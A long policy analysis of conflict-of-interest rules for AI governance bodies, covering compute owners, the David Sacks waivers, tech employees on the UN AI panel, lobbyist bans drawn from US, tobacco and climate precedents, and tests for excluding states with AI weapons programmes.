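A professor whose €800,000 research budget includes €100,000 of credits depends on the company for 12.5% of it, which is above one limit and below the other. The result also depends on whether the panel values the credits at their list price or at what they cost the company. Either limit would wrongly admit a professor whose credits make up 5% of the budget but who could not run large models without them. A better test for computing credits is whether the professor could continue the research if the company withdrew them.

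Under the Code of Federal Regulations, exclusion instead depends on the decision being made. For example, a company pays a university to help develop a kidney device, and a researcher from that university joins a government committee. The researcher may assess the company's heart device, because the committee's conclusions will not affect the contract. The researcher may not assess the kidney device if the committee's findings could require the university to do more testing. By this reasoning, a professor with Google credits could vote on a Google model, because the decision would not directly change the credits.

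That may be too generous. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may expect future work to depend on favourable findings even when their current fee does not. A professor who needs new credits every year is in a similar position.

### David Sacks's waivers

American officials whose interests exceed the limits can ask for a waiver. Under section 208(b)(1), the official who appointed them may grant one if the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Members of federal advisory committees can also get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The second test suits a panel that is short of experts, but it allows much larger conflicts.

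David Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the White House as a special government employee, advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived "any conflict of interest" in certain matters concerning digital assets, according to The Lever. The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", which affect a class of companies without involving specific ones. Sacks could therefore work on rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry, but the waiver did not cover, for example, a contract with a single company in which he had invested.

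A White House memo that became public in June indicated that Sacks was selling stakes in AI developers and large data-centre owners, such as xAI and Meta, Axios (2025) reported. By December he had also sold his holdings in Amazon. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

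Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance, saying they in effect promised not to prosecute Sacks for acts that would ordinarily break the law. That month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Sacks had helped shape the order, and OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it.

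Sacks defended himself on his podcast, saying the job had cost him a substantial amount of money because he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments. Steve Bannon, who opposed his policies, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgement.

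Sacks's sales are evidence that he gave something up, but they don't show how much his remaining investments were worth to him. The number 400 doesn't show it either, since many of the stakes could be tiny. The approval is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trump had fired the head of the ethics office a month before the first waiver. It is also hard to see why Sacks needed waivers if he had no conflicts of interest.

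Outsiders could not settle the question because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, this meant nobody could check the factual claims in the first waiver. In September 2025, members of Congress opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days his status allowed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). He has since left the post and co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to a critical profile, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

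Strict limits on shares would have made little difference here, because the White House could waive them for its own adviser. An AI body could avoid this by having someone who did not choose the member decide on waivers. It could also publish the member's declaration with each waiver, so that readers could compare the reasons with the holdings.

### Four members of the UN panel

The UN's AI panel has no limits on shares or jobs to waive, only its duty to disclose conflicts. Oweke does not name the four members who have their main jobs at large American technology firms, but the United Nations' biographies list four people in such posts:

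- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta who works on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company, and a professor at Stanford.

A rule against employees of the five largest compute owners would exclude three of the four and admit Savarese. The EU's rule against employees of AI providers would probably exclude all four. It is unclear how many a limit on shareholdings would exclude, because the panel's declarations are not public. The UN's limit of two people per nationality or affiliation affected none of them, since they work for four different companies and none is listed as American.

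They also differ in how directly the panel's findings could affect their work. Nickel studies the governance of frontier AI for a company that develops it, so his job overlaps almost completely with the panel's subject. Tadesse's laboratory works with governments and charities, and a finding about frontier models might not affect it. But both depend on their employers for their salaries. Oweke notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. A member employed by such a company might avoid a topic even without a financial interest in it.

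Removing all four would cost the panel a tenth of its members and some of its inside knowledge of large AI companies.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives compute owners a much larger role in its AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs the commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Axios reports that its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of the AI developer Cohere, and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia. According to Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), the commission launched on 2 July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including heads of state and heads of UN agencies.

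The AI for Good Global Commission's stated purpose is to find practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and "enhance human capability". Its *Strategic Overview* includes the effects of concentrated computing power and data among its subjects, so several members would be examining their own companies' market power.

The commission has since chosen three focus areas, none of which mentions that concentration. One is how much intervention AI needs and from whom, which concerns how strictly governments should regulate the companies represented on the commission. Another is closing the gap in AI infrastructure, especially in developing countries. Those countries may well need more data centres, but building them would also bring orders to Amazon and Nvidia. Readers could better judge a recommendation to build them if the commission stated which members would profit.

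ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, signed by more than 45 organisations and experts, objects to the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation. It calls governments and industry "indispensable participants" and does not ask the ITU to remove the companies. The signatories asked for independent participation within the commission, regular ways to contribute to its work, and an explanation of how it relates to other UN bodies, including the scientific panel. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone, is a member of that panel.

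They offered to meet the ITU's head in Geneva the same week. The ITU has published no known reply. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's website, new commissioners will join and widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives", but the site does not mention the letter. The new commissioners could challenge the companies' claims, but they would need access to the companies' data to do it well.

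### The case for including owners

Compute owners and the developers who rent from them know things that nobody else does, and they must carry out whatever rules emerge. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* summarises the problem as "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". Companies developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Governments that write rules without these owners and developers may misunderstand the technology or demand what engineers cannot do.

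Companies' knowledge supports giving them a right to speak more than a right to vote, as with the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A regulator with legal powers can also demand a company's records. Companies' knowledge already gives them influence without a vote. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI developers largely decide what outside evaluators test, who does the testing and what becomes public, because they hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need.

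The argument from implementation is stronger for bodies whose decisions have no legal force. A company can ignore voluntary rules, and having a vote might make it more willing to follow them. But it might also use its vote to ensure the rules require nothing new. The centre's paper analyses the problem and leaves proposals for a later publication, so it does not settle which is more likely.

The paper also questions treating the "private sector" as a single group. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to rent out computing power, Meta has no cloud business, and Google both rents out its hardware and trains its own models on it. A delegate from one owner therefore cannot represent the others.

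### Votes in proportion to investment

Some organisations give the most votes to the members that invest the most. If an AI body gave votes in proportion to computing power, the five largest owners would have 71% of them, enough for a two-thirds majority. The body could hardly adopt a limit that those owners opposed.

Forethought has outlined a less extreme version for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The proposal divides the project's equity as follows:

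| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding countries | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

Under Forethought's proposal, countries gain votes by buying equity in the project. Private companies may also buy shares and receive part of the profits, but they cannot vote. The project would hire one or more companies to build its AI. Forethought keeps companies off the board to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments.

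Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project ignored those shares when counting votes, the American share would rise from 52% to 67.5% (52 ÷ 77). That is just over two-thirds, so the United States would then need only the agreement of six of the nine founders to make a major decision.

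Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to secure American participation, since the United States could otherwise build AGI alone. The argument concerns power rather than impartial judgement, and Forethought presents the details as tentative. A similar argument could justify giving companies votes if a body could not function without them, but needing their participation would not make them better judges of whether their own models are dangerous.

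### State-owned compute

These definitions all leave open what "private" means. Epoch AI's figures do not settle it, because their category for China covers companies based there, whether or not the state owns them. If the UN panel barred employees of private compute owners and set a low threshold for hardware, Barral, Nickel and Tadesse would have to leave. Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, could argue that he should stay because the Russian state controls the bank. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with government backing, so the rule would not apply to his present job.

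The head of a state-owned data centre may have as much to lose from a cap on training runs as the head of a private one. The centre could lose income, budget or prestige, any of which can be a secondary interest that distorts judgement. Excluding only private owners would also favour countries in which the state owns more of the hardware. Companies could avoid the exclusion by moving a data centre into a joint venture in which a government fund holds 51%.

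For members serving in a personal capacity, it would be better to drop the word "private" and ask whether the member's employer depends on hardware that the body's decisions could restrict. That test would treat Sberbank and Microsoft alike. It would not work for government delegates, because many states own supercomputers and would lose their vote. A rule for delegates would need a narrower basis than ownership, such as how the state uses the hardware.

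## Lobbyists: what earlier bans did

A body can look up who owns shares or runs a data centre, but lobbyists are harder to identify because many people lobby part-time under another job title. A rule against lobbyists must therefore first define who counts as one. The United States used its lobbying register to decide. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty covers the whole tobacco industry and anyone who works for its interests. Industry delegates can attend UN climate talks but are asked whom they work for.

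### The American ban

On 18 June 2010, President Barack Obama told federal agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to their advisory committees. The White House had encouraged them to do so since September 2009, according to Inside Political Law's *Court Upholds Ban on Lobbyists Serving on Advisory Committees* (2012).

Many people who lobby do not have to register. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the test in *Autor v. Pritzker* (2014), its ruling on the ban. People must register if a client pays them, they have made more than one lobbying contact for that client, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for that client over three months. An executive who works 300 hours in a quarter for a cloud company and lobbies for 59 of them is just below the threshold. A colleague who works 100 hours for the same company and lobbies for 25 must register, despite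 doing less than half as much lobbying.

Some of the loudest criticism came from the 16 Industry Trade Advisory Committees, which advise the government on trade agreements. HuffPost reported that at least 130 of their roughly 400 members were lobbyists. Congress had created these committees to tell the president what private industry wants, and every member needed a sponsor such as a company or trade association. The aerospace committee included people from Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Boeing could keep its seat under the ban by sending an executive who was not a registered lobbyist.

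Six registered lobbyists sued. They argued that the ban penalised them for petitioning the government, a right that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, the government can refuse someone a benefit for many reasons, but it generally can't require them to give up a constitutional right in exchange for it. Here the benefit was a committee seat, and lobbyists could qualify for it only by lobbying less.

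The government replied that presidents are free to choose their advisers, and that the public has no right to a hearing when officials make policy. A district court agreed and dismissed the case in September 2012. The appeals court reinstated it in January 2014, pointing out that the dispute concerned committees that Congress had created, not the president's choice of a chief of staff. It left the ban in place but told the lower court to weigh the government's reasons for excluding lobbyists against the burden on their rights.

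According to the D.C. Circuit's second *Autor v. Pritzker* decision (2016), the lower court never weighed the competing interests because the White House budget office narrowed the ban first. The government would probably have struggled to justify excluding industry lobbyists from committees that exist to represent industry. It would have a stronger case for excluding them from a panel of impartial experts, but the lawsuit did not concern one. The First Amendment does not bind a UN panel, though it would apply to an AI committee that an American agency set up.

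### The 2014 revision

The revised ban, which the Federal Register (2014) published in August of that year, covers only members who serve in an "individual capacity", the American term for a personal capacity. Lobbyists may sit as representatives of a company, an industry, a union or an environmental group. The other provisions vary in strictness:

- The ban extends to subcommittees, to working groups and to US delegations to international bodies.
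- Agencies cannot grant waivers, even to someone with unique expertise.
- Lobbyists may still testify and send in evidence, and committees should try to hear from other people too.
- People who work for an organisation that lobbies, but who are not on the federal register themselves, may serve.
- Former lobbyists qualify once they have stopped lobbying and left the register, with no fixed cooling-off period. Three quarters without an entry in the lobbying reports also counts, if they really have stopped.

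KEI's *OMB's Revised Guidance on Appointment of Lobbyists to Federal Advisory Committees* argues that the exemption for representatives could hardly be a bigger loophole, because a lobbyist's whole job is to represent others. The objection is fair for any committee where representatives vote, but it matters less if the committee only reports each interest group's views.

### People who left the register

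The ban gave lobbyists a reason to deregister. In 2012 the newspaper The Hill found at least 22 trade committee members who had cancelled their registrations after the policy began (Gaffney, *Defying Ban, Lobbyists De-Register to Serve on Advisory Committees*, 2012). That is about a sixth of the 130 lobbyists in the earlier count. Another 36 members had been registered at some point before they joined a committee, but some may have deregistered for unrelated reasons.

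A wider study by the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that tracks money in politics, looked at what lobbyists did after leaving the register. Of the 1,732 lobbyists who stopped reporting any activity in 2012, 46% (about 800 people) still worked for the employers they had lobbied for in 2011, according to the Washington Examiner's *Liberal good government reforms fail again*. Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) reported the study's conclusion that many had moved into jobs such as policy adviser, where they could influence policy without having to report it. Some may have kept their jobs but given up lobbying, and the figures don't distinguish them from those who continued to influence policy unreported.

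The ban explains only some of the departures from the lobbying register. The number of people leaving rose from 548 in 2007 to 3,627 in 2008, before Obama took office, and fell to 1,467 in 2009, according to HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010). Congress had tightened the disclosure law in 2007, which may have led people to remove old names from their forms. The people who left in 2009 had lobbied more recently than those who left in 2008, so more of them may have been active lobbyists with something to gain from leaving. The 22 committee members are better evidence of the ban's effect because they stood to lose their seats.

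Agencies had little means of detecting people who deregistered but kept lobbying. The 2014 guidance lets them rely on a search of the register or a signed statement from the candidate, and neither would reveal that an executive had cut lobbying from 25% to 19% of their time.

*Lobbyist ban leads to brain drain on fed advisory boards* (Williams, 2012) quotes three committee chairs as saying the rule had deprived them of a ready supply of experts. They may have been right, but nobody seems to have measured the loss, and chairs have their own reasons to want familiar colleagues back. The watchdog group POGO supported the ban, but in *It's Final* it expected industry to go on dominating many committees through executives, board members and consultants who were not registered lobbyists. If the chairs and POGO were both right, the government lost some knowledgeable members without making its committees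 much more independent.

By contrast, the European Commission's registration requirement for its expert groups gives lobbyists who want a seat a reason to register. An AI body that barred everyone on a register would discourage registration and make an already incomplete register less complete. The body would do better to define lobbying by what people are paid to do and use the register only as one way of checking.

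### The tobacco rule

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In November 2008, the treaty's member countries agreed on how to apply this article in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. According to a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the guidelines recommend that governments keep the industry's representatives, and any entity acting to further its interests, off every body, committee or advisory group that sets or implements public health policy. They also recommend that governments exclude the industry's employees from their delegations to the treaty's meetings.

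This rule closes the gap in the American ban by excluding a tobacco company's vice-president, engineer and lobbyist, however they divide their time. Some governments also count organisations linked to the industry as part of it. The UK government's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry* does this for any trade body, association or other organisation that tobacco companies participate in or fund.

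The *Handbook on Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025) gives examples of how countries put the guidelines into effect. Uganda and Botswana wrote Article 5.3 into national law, the Philippines put it into its civil service rules, and Britain, Canada and Australia issued guidance to officials. Officials usually risk less by ignoring guidance than by breaking a law.

State-owned companies are harder to exclude, because the government that should exclude them also owns them. In China, the agency that regulates tobacco and the company that makes nearly all the country's cigarettes are largely the same organisation under two names. The guidelines recommend that governments treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, keep its managers away from tobacco policy and leave its representatives out of delegations. The handbook presents Thailand as a country that treats its state-owned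 company like any other. The same approach would settle the case of the Sberbank director on the UN's AI panel. But a finance ministry that depends on a state company's profits can still argue for the company's interests, even if the company's employees are excluded.

### How well governments comply

The most recent measure of compliance is the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which covers 100 countries from April 2023 to March 2025, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025). Campaign groups in each country answer 20 questions using public information, and a lower score means less interference. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* reports that 46 of the 90 countries also in the 2023 edition scored worse and 34 scored better. The countries that scored worse had let the industry into policymaking,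 met it without telling the public or accepted its donations, among other failures, according to GGTC's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025).

New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd on the Global Tobacco Interference Index in two years. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes this to the repeal of the country's smoke-free generation laws, tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris, and people moving between political and lobbying jobs. All of these could happen without a tobacco employee sitting on a committee.

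The index has weaknesses as evidence about exclusion. It counts policies that favour the industry as signs of interference, so it cannot easily show whether keeping the industry out leads to stricter policy. Countries that publish more about their meetings may also look worse than secretive ones. The organisations that score the countries campaign for tobacco control, and *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) acknowledges support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. Still, the index is reasonably good evidence that a rule nearly two decades old has not kept the industry away from governments, even though almost every country has joined the treaty.

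### Does the comparison with tobacco hold?

WHO applies a stricter rule to itself. Its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which member states adopted in 2016, bars any engagement with the tobacco industry, organisations that work to further its interests, or the arms industry. An AI body could adopt a similar rule for AI developers, and campaigners sometimes call for one.

The usual objection to treating AI companies like tobacco companies is that governments want what AI companies make. Hospitals, schools and ministries use AI, so a government that refused to talk to AI companies would be refusing to talk to its own suppliers. The British guidance calls the conflict between tobacco companies and public health "fundamental and irreconcilable", since the companies do well only if people smoke, but an AI developer may profit from making its models safer.

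The arms industry complicates this objection. Governments want weapons too, and they buy nearly everything arms makers sell, yet they agreed that WHO should keep away from the companies. A product's usefulness therefore does not determine whether its makers belong in a particular body. It matters more whether the body can do its job without them. WHO can treat the wounded without an arms maker's advice, and it can measure the harm from cigarettes by studying smokers. A panel on AI risk, however, would know much less about unreleased models if it never spoke to their developers.

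As with compute owners, this is a reason to hear from the companies but not to give them votes. The tobacco guidelines also permit contact with the industry when officials need it to regulate and hold it in the open, so their rule on committee membership could work better for AI than the WHO rule against all engagement.

### Climate talks: admission with disclosure

UN climate summits, known as COPs, have no rule excluding fossil fuel companies. Countries make the decisions by consensus, and companies attend as observers or on badges from governments. Disclosure began with COP28 in 2023. The Journal reported that the registration form started asking participants about their relationship with the body that nominated them, and that the public list started recording refusals to answer.

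From COP30 in 2025, observers could also name who paid for their trip and declare that their participation was in line with the climate treaties' aims. Both questions are optional, but the list shows who declined to answer, according to the UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*. They do not apply to people on government badges.

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups, uses these lists to count lobbyists. Global Witness published the figures in *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* and *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. The figures for later summits come from allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025) and Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026).

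| Summit | People counted | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602, or about 1 in 25 participants | Fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | 501, from 103 groups | Delegates of groups in any industry with a poor record on climate lobbying |

The coalition changed which groups it counted for COP31, so the last figure does not show that attendance by fossil fuel companies fell by two thirds. It now counts groups that InfluenceMap, a think tank, scores as obstructing climate policy or clearly out of line with it. That leaves out an oil company with a better score and brings in Amazon, which sent 12 people. The total of 501 is the sum of the coalition's figures for each route into the summit.

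For COP30 the coalition's researchers read the list line by line, and a script flagged people they had identified in earlier years. They counted anyone whose organisation they could reasonably assume wanted to influence policy in the fossil fuel industry's interests. The figure is too low in that they could not count people who left out their affiliation. But it may be inflated by the 60 delegates from Abeeólica, Brazil's wind power association, which the coalition lists as a trade association representing the fossil fuel industry. Oil companies also invest in wind farms, which may explain that classification, but many of the 60 probably had no wish to defend oil.

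Government badges are the main weakness of the system. At COP31, 222 of the 501 delegates came on "Party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams, and 31 belonged to countries' negotiating delegations. A Transparency International analysis, reported in *COP31* (Gulati, 2026), found that 19% of all national delegates withheld their relationship to whoever had nominated them, or 42% counting those who described themselves only as guests.

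At COP29 and COP30, the European Commission gave its badges only to people representing EU institutions and screened out anyone with fossil fuel ties. Transparency International's *COP Talks* found that nine EU member states still brought 63 people with such ties to COP30, most of them from utilities, finance and infrastructure firms rather than oil and gas companies. The EU as a whole brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 after public pressure, according to *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026). But *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Italy's number rose from 12 to 50.

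An AI body made up of states would have the same problem. If it barred lobbyists from observer seats but let each government choose its own delegates, companies would ask governments for places in their delegations. The tobacco guidelines at least include a recommendation that states not nominate industry employees.

Disclosure also depends on the organiser continuing to publish the answers. *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List* (Sherrington, Carlile and Wear, 2026) reports that the UN biodiversity convention removed company names from the delegate list for its October 2026 summit. Without those names, nobody could repeat the climate coalition's count for that summit from the list alone.

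### Lobbying on AI

According to OpenSecrets, 648 organisations reported lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. An organisation that mentions AI once in its reports counts as much as a developer that lobbies on little else, so these figures measure how many organisations lobby on AI rather than how much each one lobbies.

European figures cover the whole digital industry. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated from the EU register that technology companies and their associations spend €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. The groups counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament.

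Much of the industry's influence on the AI Act comes through people who would not call themselves lobbyists. The Act leaves many technical details to standards, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so these shares describe who writes the drafts rather than who approves them. A ban on lobbyists would not apply to a cloud company's engineer who helps decide how the law defines adequate testing, even though that engineer may have more influence than a lobbyist who meets a member of parliament.

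In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies influence it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned companies' influence over academics, nine their control of information, seven the industry's social status, and seven its influence on the media. The interviews record the beliefs of a small group of experts, not how well any channel works. But if the experts were roughly right, a ban on lobbyists would address part of one channel out of six.

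Companies have since also turned to election spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Membership rules for an expert panel cannot restrict election spending, but a panel could ask its members whether they advise such a fund.

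### How far a ban should reach

A ban limited to registered lobbyists is easy to avoid, while one based on industry funding can exclude most of the field. The table shows how three possible tests would apply to people who might want a seat in a personal capacity. The activity test would bar anyone who was paid in the past year to influence public decisions on AI or to direct others in doing so.

| Candidate | American test: on the federal register | British tobacco test, applied to AI: industry participation or funding | Activity test |
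|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbyist for a cloud company | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| The lobbyist's manager, who is not registered | Admitted | Barred | Barred |
| Consultant who spends 15% of a developer's contract on lobbying | Admitted | Barred | Barred |
| Technical employee of a trade association who does no lobbying | Admitted | Barred | Admitted |
| Researcher at a think tank that gets 5% of its income from a developer | Admitted | Barred | Admitted, unless the job includes advocacy |
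| Registered lobbyist for an AI safety charity with no industry money | Barred | Admitted | Barred |

The British test works for tobacco because a health charity can easily manage without tobacco money. Academic AI research depends so heavily on companies that whole universities could count as part of the industry under the same test. The activity test is narrower, but the body would have to find out what work candidates do. It could start by asking them to sign a statement about paid advocacy, extending the EU form's question about testimony.

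The activity test would also exclude advocates for AI safety, which many of them would consider unfair, since a charity does not earn more if a panel finds a model dangerous. POGO made a related argument in 2011 when it asked the US government to allow waivers for qualified people if neither they nor their employers had a financial interest in a committee's work. The government refused. POGO is a non-profit, so its proposal would have helped groups like its own, but the distinction between financial and non-financial interests is reasonable. Some proposals build in this distinction from the start. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) recommended an expert group of about 30 on the EU's rules for online platforms, with independent experts, civil society organisations and public authorities but no companies.

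However, non-financial interests matter too. A charity's lobbyist would probably favour the charity's side even on a fixed salary, like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment. Donors may also have money at stake. Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports much AI safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Strict rules on AI could reduce the value of that investment, or protect it by holding back Anthropic's competitors. In either case, a panel member whose salary depends on such a donor should declare that connection.

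Barring both company and charity lobbyists would weaken small charities more than companies. A company without a seat can still use its data, research grants and standards engineers to exert influence, while a small charity may have few other means of influence. Barring all advocates is therefore easiest to defend on a panel whose members are expected to use their own judgement. Where members represent interests, small charities need a seat of their own, and their declarations should list their donors.

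## States with AI weapons programmes: definitions and precedents

A ban on states with AI weapons programmes depends on what their armed forces do, which is harder to establish than what a lobbyist does for pay because governments keep much of it secret. Governments also disagree about what an AI weapon is. Existing treaty bodies offer little precedent for taking away a state's vote merely because it has a weapon. They have suspended states for breaking rules, and some reserve seats for the states with the most advanced technology.

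### Four ways to define a programme

The choice of test determines whether an AI body would exclude nobody or most of its members:

| A state loses its vote if it... | States the rule would probably reach |
|---|---|
| has fielded an autonomous weapon | At least 30 if defensive guns count; otherwise Israel, China, India, South Korea, Turkey and some others |
| declares a military AI budget | The United States and other governments that publish detailed defence budgets |
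| uses AI for any military purpose | Every NATO member, China, Russia, India, Israel, Ukraine and most other states with modern armed forces |
| has used an AI weapon unlawfully, according to a court or treaty body | None known |

The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Phalanx gun, which many navies mount on their warships, fits that description when it shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). Exempting weapons that only defend a ship or a base would shorten the list of countries, but the definition would still cover Israel's Harpy drone, which circles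 over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Israel has sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others.

With that exemption, the rule might not cover the United States. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The command is good evidence of a programme, but a rule about fielded weapons would not apply until the weapons were in service.

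A budget test would be easier to apply, but it would penalise openness. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. China publishes no comparable figure, so *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, uses procurement records to estimate Chinese military spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year. A government that wanted to keep its vote could stop publishing its figure or move the money to a general software budget line, much as some American lobbyists left the register after the ban.

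A test based on any military use of AI would be harder to avoid, but it would leave few voters. NATO bought an AI system for its military command in 2025, so all 32 allies would arguably lose their votes, including Iceland, which has no army. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the UN's AI panel, but under this test only Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, could have voted.

A finding of unlawful use is the fairest test for the accused state, because somebody has to examine its conduct first. But such findings would be hard to make. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not make clear whether any attack had happened that way. According to Stanciuc, campaigners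 say armies have also tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

A state's diplomatic position is a poor substitute for these tests. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China and Turkey did not, though both have bought the Harpy. A rule that excluded opponents of a treaty would encourage governments to vote for talks while building the weapons.

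### Why a programme is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but an AI weapon may differ from a civilian product only in its software. A drone that recognises vehicles from the air could help a farmer find a lost tractor or an army find tanks. The army's version might require an operator to approve each attack, but a software update could remove that step from a whole fleet overnight. An inspector who examined the drones the day before would find that every attack needed approval, and an inspector who examined the wreckage after an attack might be unable to tell whether anybody had approved it.

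General-purpose models make verification harder still. The same unmodified language model can summarise reports for a health ministry or intelligence about possible targets. An inspector would need to see how the army uses the model, and armies do that work on classified networks. A falsely accused state could hardly clear itself without showing its enemies how its weapons work.

Lawmakers usually avoid the problem by regulating use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have some influence over AI but no frontier developer. Their prohibitions concerned uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, so enforcement has to wait for harm. A voting rule based on unlawful use would have the same delay, allowing a state to help write the limits on autonomous weapons until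 somebody proved that it had misused one.

### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, but they last did so in 2003. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto.

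Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

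Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority weakened its text to win the two countries over:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate".
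- On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
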